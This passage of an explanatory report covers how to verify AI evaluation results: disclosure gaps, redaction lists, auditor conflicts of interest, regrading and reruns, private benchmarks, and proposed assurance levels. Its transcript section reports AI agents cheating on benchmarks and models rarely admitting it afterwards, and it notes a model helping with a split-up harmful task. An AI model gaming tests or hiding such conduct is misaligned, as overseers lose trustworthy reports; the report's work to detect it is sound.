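Staufer and colleagues looked beyond biology to 25 papers on evaluating and auditing AI. They scored how strongly each paper recommended reporting nine things. The three general ones were an evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limitations. The other six were who evaluated the model, what they tested, how they tested it, what access they had, the integrity of the process (including how the evaluators were chosen and paid), and whether anyone reviewed the work. Stating assumptions was a central argument in 23 of the papers, while only 11 mentioned integrity.

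They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on the same nine items, giving each item 0, 1 or 2. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what they tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only three gave any information about integrity, mostly about contracts with human baseline participants. The literature almost unanimously recommends stating assumptions, but 12 reports did so minimally and none comprehensively. No report explained what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model.

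Ghosh and colleagues used their software to monitor reporting across 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. The software gathers results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and checks which fields contain information. Repeating a test requires knowing at least the temperature and the token limit, and for agents also details such as the harness. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

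The median benchmark had information in about three of the 28 fields (10.7%). Benchmark makers probably write down more than this. The monitor had matching records of a benchmark's design for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields may be empty because it had no source for them. Similarly, a developer may have stated the temperature in a document the monitor never collected.

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the monitor's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of the gaps are probably due to chance.

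Evaluation reports omit settings so often that a missing one is weak evidence that the developer is hiding something. A developer that leaves something out on purpose should therefore say so, or readers will assume it was an oversight.

### What to withhold and what to publish instead

ISED recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with different amounts of detail for three audiences. The public gets enough detail to understand the results without aiding misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The model's developer may need everything, including the weaknesses an outside evaluator found, so it can fix them.

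The audiences need different details about an attack method. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The developer needs the exact prompt to fix the problem, and a government institute may need it to test other models, but publishing it would give attackers instructions. In the public report, the evaluator can instead state that the attack exists and how many hours it took to find, as long as these details don't help anyone reconstruct it.

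Hazardous questions need similar care, because a good test of weapons knowledge contains correct answers about weapons. ISED advises evaluators to publish how they created and checked the questions, with descriptive data and possibly synthetic examples. Evaluators can also publish a real question with the dangerous parts blacked out. STREAM includes a model example of a question that asks for a detailed protocol for modifying a pathogen. The example omits the pathogen and the method but includes the four things a good answer must contain, the approximate length of the missing steps (600 words) and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test. Readers can still see that the question requires detailed planning and not just recall.

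One such example would have helped readers of the Claude Opus 4 report, which included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether these required simple facts or reasoning and planning.

Even harmless test questions may need to stay private to prevent contamination. ISED suggests withholding some of them and comparing the model's scores on the public and private parts. If the parts are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public part suggests that the model saw those questions in training. How much to withhold is still debated. ISED argues that it has to be a large share, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Publishing a single example is much less risky. The laboratory developer could take it from its five exploration questions, which don't count towards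 the score.

Very little else in the laboratory record needs protection. Nobody could misuse the fact that the temperature was 1, that the model refused five questions, or that the developer cut the number of attempts from five to one.

### Secrecy as cover for selective omission

A developer might also prefer to leave out these harmless details. Security is a convenient excuse for doing so, because outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the missing material. Dhar and colleagues use the term "compliance washing" for meeting a disclosure rule with information that is incomplete, selectively positive or methodologically weak. STREAM cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

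Governments also withhold information about testing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A customer who hears that a model went through the government's testing therefore has little idea what the tests involved, though there may be good reasons for the secrecy.

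The best answer to this objection is for the report to list every redaction with its reason, and for an outsider to see the full text. STREAM has a similar rule. It doesn't penalise a developer for omitting sensitive details if the report confirms that an independent party received them and includes a statement from that party about them. Here is an invented list for the laboratory test:

| Withheld | Reason | Published instead | Who saw the full version |
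|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 final questions and answers | Hazard and contamination | One redacted example, its difficulty, and how the biologists wrote the set | A government institute |
| Wording of the four tuning prompts | Commercial | The number of prompts and the score for each | A government institute |
| Names of the biologists | Privacy | Their qualifications and employer | Nobody |
| Scores by topic | "Security" | Nothing | Nobody |

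The officer should ask about the last entry. An attacker might use scores by topic to learn where the model is most useful, but the scores might also reveal that it got 97% on the most dangerous topic. The officer can't tell which from the list, but can use it to ask a specific question. Labeling hazard and commercial reasons separately also helps, because protecting a company's methods is a weaker reason to keep safety evidence from the public.

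A list like this includes only what the developer admits to withholding. If the developer ran a second set of questions and never mentioned it, the list would still look complete. The outsider therefore needs the dated plan and the log of all runs as well as the unredacted report. A useful statement from the outsider would cover whether the reasons for withholding are genuine, whether the hidden material supports the published conclusion, and whether anything important is missing from the list.

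Even careful reporting can leave readers dependent on outside reviewers. In one of STREAM's example texts, an imaginary developer counts 12 secret threat scenarios as important evidence that its model doesn't need a higher risk rating. Readers learn almost nothing about the scenarios, so their main reason to accept the conclusion is that six government biosecurity experts confirmed it. The value of that confirmation depends on the experts' access and independence.

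### Conflicts of interest

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the model's developer or deployer, and their interests in the evaluation. Staufer and colleagues add how the evaluators were selected, who funded them and what incentives they had. STREAM also requires the developer to explain its role in any benchmark that it created with someone else. Taken together, these mean that a report should state:

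- who paid for the evaluation, and whether any payment or future work depended on the result
- how the developer chose the evaluator
- any employment, investment or other paid work that connects them
- any contract terms that let the developer limit the tests, the time available or what the evaluator could publish
- what part the developer played in writing the questions, the answer key and the threshold

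A developer that tests its own model has the most obvious conflict of interest, and can state it briefly: "Our own staff wrote the questions and set the threshold. We would pay for the stronger safeguards if the model reached it." The two outside biologists who calibrated the grader were paid by the hour, so they had no direct stake in the verdicts, but the report should mention any other work they do for the company. The report doesn't have to name them, since Staufer and colleagues accept anonymous or combined descriptions of evaluators' backgrounds.

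Few laws, standards or company policies address disclosure of this information. Of the 21 that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight covered disclosure about the integrity of the process, and two covered disclosure of the evaluators' access and resources.

Readers also need to know who controlled the final text. SecureBio follows principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and has published some of its pre-release assessments independently of the developers. A developer that quotes an outside evaluator in its report should state whether the evaluator approved the wording and whether it was free to publish a different conclusion.

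## Checking a reported result

Even with a careful report, the procurement officer has only the developer's word for the 83%. An auditor could spend an hour checking the report for gaps, or several months on a new experiment. The table lists seven checks in order of increasing effort.

| Check | Access needed | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report for gaps | The public report | Missing conditions, impossible figures | False figures that are complete and consistent |
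| Recompute the score | The grade for every question | Wrong totals, dropped questions, wrong intervals | Wrong grades |
| Regrade a sample | Questions, answers, marking guide, qualified markers | Grading errors | Unsuitable questions, poor elicitation |
| Read transcripts | Full logs, including tool use | Shortcuts, broken tasks, refusals, cut-off answers | Runs missing from the logs |
| Rerun the test | Model, questions, harness, settings | Wrong settings, lucky or invented scores | Faults in the test itself |
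| Use held-back or new questions | The model, and questions its developer has not seen | Contamination, prompts fitted to the old questions | A test of the wrong ability |
| Test the claim by a different method | The model, and often human participants | A score that says little about real use | Effects too small for the study to detect |

### Reading the report and recomputing the score

A reader can look for gaps with just the report and a list such as STREAM's criteria, and can also check whether the figures are possible. For example, one attempt at each of 100 questions, marked right or wrong, can't produce a score of 83.4%. The laboratory developer's counts of right, wrong, refused and cut-off answers add up to 100, but invented figures could add up too.

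Recomputing a reported score requires item-level data, which is the record of each question, answer and grade behind the total. Question numbers and grades are enough to check the arithmetic, so a developer can share those without revealing hazardous questions or answers.

The auditor should start by counting how many of the evaluation's questions were used. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench's 500 programming tasks when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. With a record for each task, a reader can see which ones are missing and whether other models often failed them.

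### Regrading a sample

Suppose an auditor draws 60 answers at random from a test with thousands of them, regrades each one and finds no errors. The grader could still be making some. If its true error rate is p, the chance of drawing 60 answers without a single error is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

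A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer:

upper bound ≈ 3 / number of answers checked

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 answers without an error, the rule gives an upper bound of 5%. A bound of 1% requires about 300 such answers, and 0.1% requires about 3,000. With one error among the 60, the upper bound rises to 7.7%, and with three it rises to 12.4%.

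The rule assumes that the auditor notices every error. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives sample sizes for reviewers who miss some. A 5% bound requires about 75 items (60 / 0.8) if people catch 80% of errors, and about 120 if an automated reviewer catches half.

The laboratory test has only 100 answers, so checking 60 leaves just 40 unseen. If the 60 contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the other 40 contain at most three. Grading errors are then very unlikely to account for the seven points between 83% and 90%. To be equally confident that the whole test contains at most one error, the auditor would have to check 78 answers without finding an error.

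In a danger test, the auditor should first reread all 17 answers marked wrong, since only those could have lost points by mistake. The earlier calibration suggests that about four of the ten answers marked wrong were actually right. Checking a random sample of 60 of the 83 accepted answers would then help find wrong answers that were marked right. The auditor should choose this sample after the developer hands over a final list, because the rule of three doesn't apply if the developer picks the 60 answers.

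### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what the model did to reach its answer. For an agent, this includes every command and every tool output. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, describe how CAISI used an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has set it up. Some agents had looked up solutions, and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. At least 4.8% of attempts succeeded by cheating on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, and at least 0.3% did on Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark.

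A spot check of 60 transcripts would have about a 95% chance of including a case at the CVE-Bench rate, but only about a 17% chance at the Cybench rate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI reviewers to search more transcripts than people could read, and having people check what the reviewers flag. CAISI's AI reviewers became more reliable when they had each task's intended solution.

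Outsiders can also check a reported result using published transcripts. After a loophole was found in SWE-bench, people went back through the public logs to see how much it had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own runs had access.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their visible reasoning. AISI's staff read transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and know of no cheating that inflated the results, but they can't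 rule out cheating they missed.

Transcripts also help reviewers find broken tasks. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners to look for four faults: access to the answers, failing tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about the answer format. The scanners found real problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some cases, and their accuracy varied a lot between benchmarks. The human reviewers could see the scanners' findings when they marked the final set of transcripts, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they are.

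Some useful scanners are much simpler. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes one that searches for error messages showing that a program the agent tried to run wasn't installed.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. A program grades each fix by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Many AI developers used it to report progress.

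OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

In 49 of these tasks, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

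The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks. A model that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty tasks may therefore have accounted for much of the apparent room for improvement.

Contamination had also raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

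The choice of tasks limited what OpenAI could find. Checking tasks that a model often fails is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it is likely to miss tests that accept incorrect work.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

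This audit did find lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, the leading model must have passed some of them. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit doesn't show how many broken tasks the filter missed or how often the engineers would call a sound task broken. Mixing some unflagged tasks into the review would have helped estimate both.

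### Rerunning the test

A rerun can catch a wrong setting, a lucky run that the developer chose to report, or an invented score. The new score will rarely match the reported one exactly. If the laboratory model's answers vary as much as in the earlier example, two honestly reported runs on the same 100 questions could differ by about 5.5 points.

Developers' scores can often be reproduced. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA-Diamond and found no significant difference from the published scores. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

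This check could easily have missed a small exaggeration. Epoch's standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points include variation from the choice of benchmark questions, but this largely cancels out in the comparison because both sides used the same questions. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the developers about one time in 16, so this is only weak evidence of exaggeration.

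Other reruns have produced very different scores. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI later tested the model and got about 10%. OpenAI had let the model use far more computing power, so each score could be accurate for the conditions of its test. A customer using the released model would probably have seen results closer to Epoch's.

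Scores can also depend on the prompt. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt supplied by the developer. An auditor should therefore first run the evaluation under the developer's exact conditions to check the reported score, then vary those conditions to see how much the score depends on them.

A rerun can also reproduce a number that people have misinterpreted. An exact repeat of the laboratory test would have the same safeguards, token limit and unchecked answer keys, so the score would probably be close to 83%. This would confirm that the developer's procedure produces that score, but the model's real ability could still be above 90%. Similarly, anyone who reran SWE-bench Verified would have rejected the same correct fixes.

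### Questions the developer has not seen

The auditor could expose some of these problems by asking the biologists for another 100 questions and comparing the scores. With 100 questions in each set, a drop from 83% would have to be about 12 points, to 71%, to be statistically significant. Even then, the new questions might be harder. Giving both sets to the same group of people would help distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty.

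CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a developer's reported score can be reproducible even when the model is less capable than the developer's chosen benchmarks suggest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to make sure it was running the model correctly. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On the benchmarks CAISI chose before seeing the results, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

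DeepSeek's model scored one point below Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and five points below it on SWE-bench Verified, which are both public. It scored 16 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, and 17 points below it on a semi-private set of abstract reasoning puzzles.

Contamination may explain part of this pattern, but the model was also 14 points behind on a public cybersecurity benchmark, where CAISI estimated its score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek may therefore have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or the private tests may measure abilities the model lacks. Outsiders can't see PortBench's questions, so they can't investigate its result as they could one from a public benchmark.

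NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme applies the idea of private questions more widely. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), NIST will publish each eligible model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. A hospital with unpublished data could learn how the leading models handle it without building its own test.

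AITE launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST intends to expand it to hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part. If NIST lets developers submit many versions of a model, they could also report only the best one, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

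### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

Private tests usually require one side to trust the other. The developer can record any questions the auditor sends to its servers, but if it hands over the model instead, somebody could copy it. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure computing between organisations. They plan to study how to run evaluations when the model, the benchmark or other data must stay confidential.

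Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted section of a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. Their method works like this:

1. The sealed section starts up with software that anyone can inspect, and the hardware signs a statement identifying that software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
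3. The sealed section decrypts both, runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a second statement, which links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test. This statement goes into a public log.
5. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype on Amazon's hardware that produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They put its cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, excluding the secure section, but their prices per token imply about 48 times when it is included. They expect graphics processors with built-in security to reduce this to about five times, though in 2025 such processors couldn't yet work together on one large model.

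The prototype also had to use a compressed copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed model, running on a graphics processor, scored 58.9%.

Both sides still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found attacks on such systems. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust by showing mathematically that someone performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. For language models, however, such proofs are far slower still.

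If only the total score leaves the sealed section, nobody can regrade a sample of answers or check the transcripts for cheating. The auditor can partly solve this by agreeing with the developer that the test will also report the number of refusals, the number of cut-off answers and the score for each topic.

### Testing the claim by a different method

A model could score 83% on new questions and still give a novice dangerous help, or score 95% and give very little. More questions of the same kind can't show how much the model helps, but an uplift study might. The auditor could give novices a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills, randomly assign half of them to use the model and the other half to use only the internet, and compare how many succeed.

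If 16 out of 40 people succeed with the model and 8 out of 40 succeed without it, the gain is 20 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 40. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 6 to 34 points, which still leaves a lot of doubt about how much the model helps.

Uplift studies can also underestimate what a skilled user could do with the model, because novices may not know how to get the best out of it. A harmless procedure may be easier or harder than the dangerous one it represents. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to these studies by CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

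If a study found that a model that scored 83% greatly increased novices' success, the developer would have good reason to lower its 90% threshold, even if every other check had confirmed the score.

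## Deciding who verifies: independence, competence and access

The procurement officer has to decide how far to trust whoever carries out these checks. The developer could use its own staff, hire an evaluator or an audit firm, or let a government institute test the model. Academics and journalists can investigate without the developer's help.

### Comparing the candidates

The ratings in this table are rough, because organisations of the same kind vary a lot.

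| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access | Speed | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team outside the development line | Low | High | Potentially complete | Fast | Strong | To the board, hardly at all to the public |
| Contracted evaluator | Medium | High in its speciality | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks to months | Strong, by contract | Reputation |
| Licensed audit firm | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Strong on evidence, often weak on AI | Broad, if a contract or law grants it | Months | Strong, by professional duty | Licence and legal liability |
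| Government institute | High from the developer, lower from politics | High in a few countries | Often deep, usually voluntary | Depends on its priorities | Strong, including for classified material | To ministers and legislators |
| Academics or journalists | High, apart from their funding | Varied | Mostly public products and sources | Days for news, months for studies | Weak | To peers, editors and courts |

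An internal team can find things that no outsider would know to look for. In the laboratory case, it might learn from talking to the evaluators that they cut the number of attempts from five to one to meet the release date. The team should report to the board rather than to the executive who wants the release. Even then, Brundage and colleagues think such teams are too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

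Contracted evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research specialise in eliciting models' capabilities. They are small organisations; Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. An organisation of that size would struggle if it lost access to a leading developer's next model.

Audit firms know how to gather evidence and keep clients' secrets, but many would need to bring in AI specialists. A licensing body can withdraw a firm's licence, which gives the firm a reason to resist pressure from its client. Legal liability has a similar effect, though it could also lead small auditors to refuse the riskiest work, since the damages might far exceed their fees.

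Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers and can employ people with security clearance. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. But a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome bad results, and most governments publish little about their tests.

Academics and journalists can publish without a developer's permission, but they usually have no more access than the public. Companies may also suspend the accounts of researchers who probe their safeguards. Journalists can rarely check a score, though they are good at finding out who paid for a test.

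The best choice therefore depends on the job. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts under that name, distinguishes producing facts about a model from analysing the evidence. A government institute's biologists could produce facts by rerunning the laboratory test with the safeguards off. A reviewer with access to the developer's records could then judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim that the model is below the threshold. Buck sees little benefit in one organisation doing both, and criticises Brundage and colleagues for combining them. They allow for specialist subcontractors but want a lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit. That seems wise, because a problem can easily be missed when there are two separate reports.

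### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit can be right about a model and still give the wrong impression of the company. They call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it represented the whole. It can happen in four ways:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the public model, while staff use a more capable internal version with fewer safeguards.
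- **Configuration drift.** The developer later gives the same model internet access or relaxes a filter, so the findings no longer apply.
- **Safe parts in an unsafe assembly.** A model refuses a harmful request in a single chat, but helps when other software splits the task into many small steps.
- **Mismatched security.** The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without any safeguards.

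They therefore want auditors to examine the models and systems, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. Hardware records can expose a large training run that nobody mentioned. Governance covers who can approve a release, what evidence they saw and what incentives they had.

Organisation-wide audits are expensive, and a customer who only wants to know whether the model really got 83 answers right doesn't need one, though a customer relying on a broader claim, such as "this developer manages dangerous capabilities responsibly", does. Auditors also need criteria to judge a company against, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. Until such criteria exist, auditors will have to rely heavily on developers' own frameworks, which are often vague.

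### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence in an audit's findings, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors' access increases with each level:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What auditors should be able to detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through its ordinary software interface, with safety filters on or off; its reasoning traces; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
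| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | More detailed model outputs; removal of safeguards; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | The internals of all models; all relevant staff, decisions and communications; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
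| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supplies |

At AAL-1, auditors can make a narrow statement about one system, for example that three weeks of testing found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They still take much of what the company tells them on trust, and Brundage and colleagues accept that people in some other fields wouldn't call this an audit. At AAL-2, auditors draw their conclusions from direct evidence. They can say that they reproduced the company's results and confirmed that it followed its own release rules.

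A conclusion at AAL-3 is very likely to be true unless someone has tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties and is designed for cases where the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day be necessary for an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected it to be achievable by the middle of that year with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were uncertain about both.

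The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is especially important in the laboratory case. An AAL-1 auditor could rerun the questions with the safety filters off, but might be unable to remove refusals that the model learned in training. The auditor would also have to trust the developer about how many runs it made, so an AAL-1 audit is weak protection against selective reporting. At AAL-2, auditors could remove the safeguards, read the dated plan and interview the people who changed the number of attempts.

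Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary sketches, and the detection columns contain expectations, not measured success rates. One way to test these expectations would be to plant known faults in a company's records and count how many the auditors find. Several contributors work for organisations that could gain from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. This is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but auditors' estimates of what they can detect deserve the same scrutiny as developers' claims about their models.

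### The industry's narrower role for outsiders

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives outside assessment a more limited role. It describes such assessment as useful "in appropriate contexts" and as a complement to internal safety work, never a replacement for it.

Under this approach, outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the whole safety argument. They can also test the developer's conclusions with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. If those specialists work under the developer's control, the check is still first-party.

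Like the Forum, Brundage and colleagues see a shortage of qualified assessors and a lack of standards, and expect internal teams to keep doing most of the safety work. The two disagree mainly about who decides when an outside check is necessary. The Forum describes developers bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. Brundage and colleagues want a minimum level of audit for every frontier developer, with auditors free to widen their inquiries.

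The Forum reasonably argues that scarce experts should concentrate on the models that matter most. It says that repeating a test is especially helpful when a model scores just below a danger threshold, as in the laboratory case. But if developers decide when to seek outside help, those with something to hide will have less reason to ask for it. A developer could instead commit in advance to an outside check whenever a score comes within, say, ten points of a threshold. That would save experts' time without letting the developer decide after seeing the result.

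Critics also worry about industry proposals that go much further. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko interviewed several sceptics for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, fears that evaluators who have a desk at the company and are invited to staff drinks would become too friendly with their hosts to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

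Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But this access can conflict with independence, because auditors who talk to staff every day will get to know them. Auditors could interview staff without working alongside them, and a second team with no social ties to the company could review their conclusions.

Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo and Edwards doubt that this distinction would hold. It would help if the auditor made its own statement about the redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where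 the report notes otherwise.

### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, illustrate the danger of financial dependence with the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Similar pressure can affect even an honest AI evaluator. It might give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a close question, or accept a scope that leaves out the most worrying system.

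A contract can guarantee the same fee whatever the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still hope for more work. Evaluators who take no fee have a similar problem if they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model.

Another common safeguard is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one client. Other fields often use 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the warning level. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist auditor would struggle to meet either limit unless it also worked for other kinds of companies.

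### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to avoid this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure air and water pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

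The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements.
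4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of these plants. Auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for particulates (fine solids and droplets in the air), but the back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

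The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

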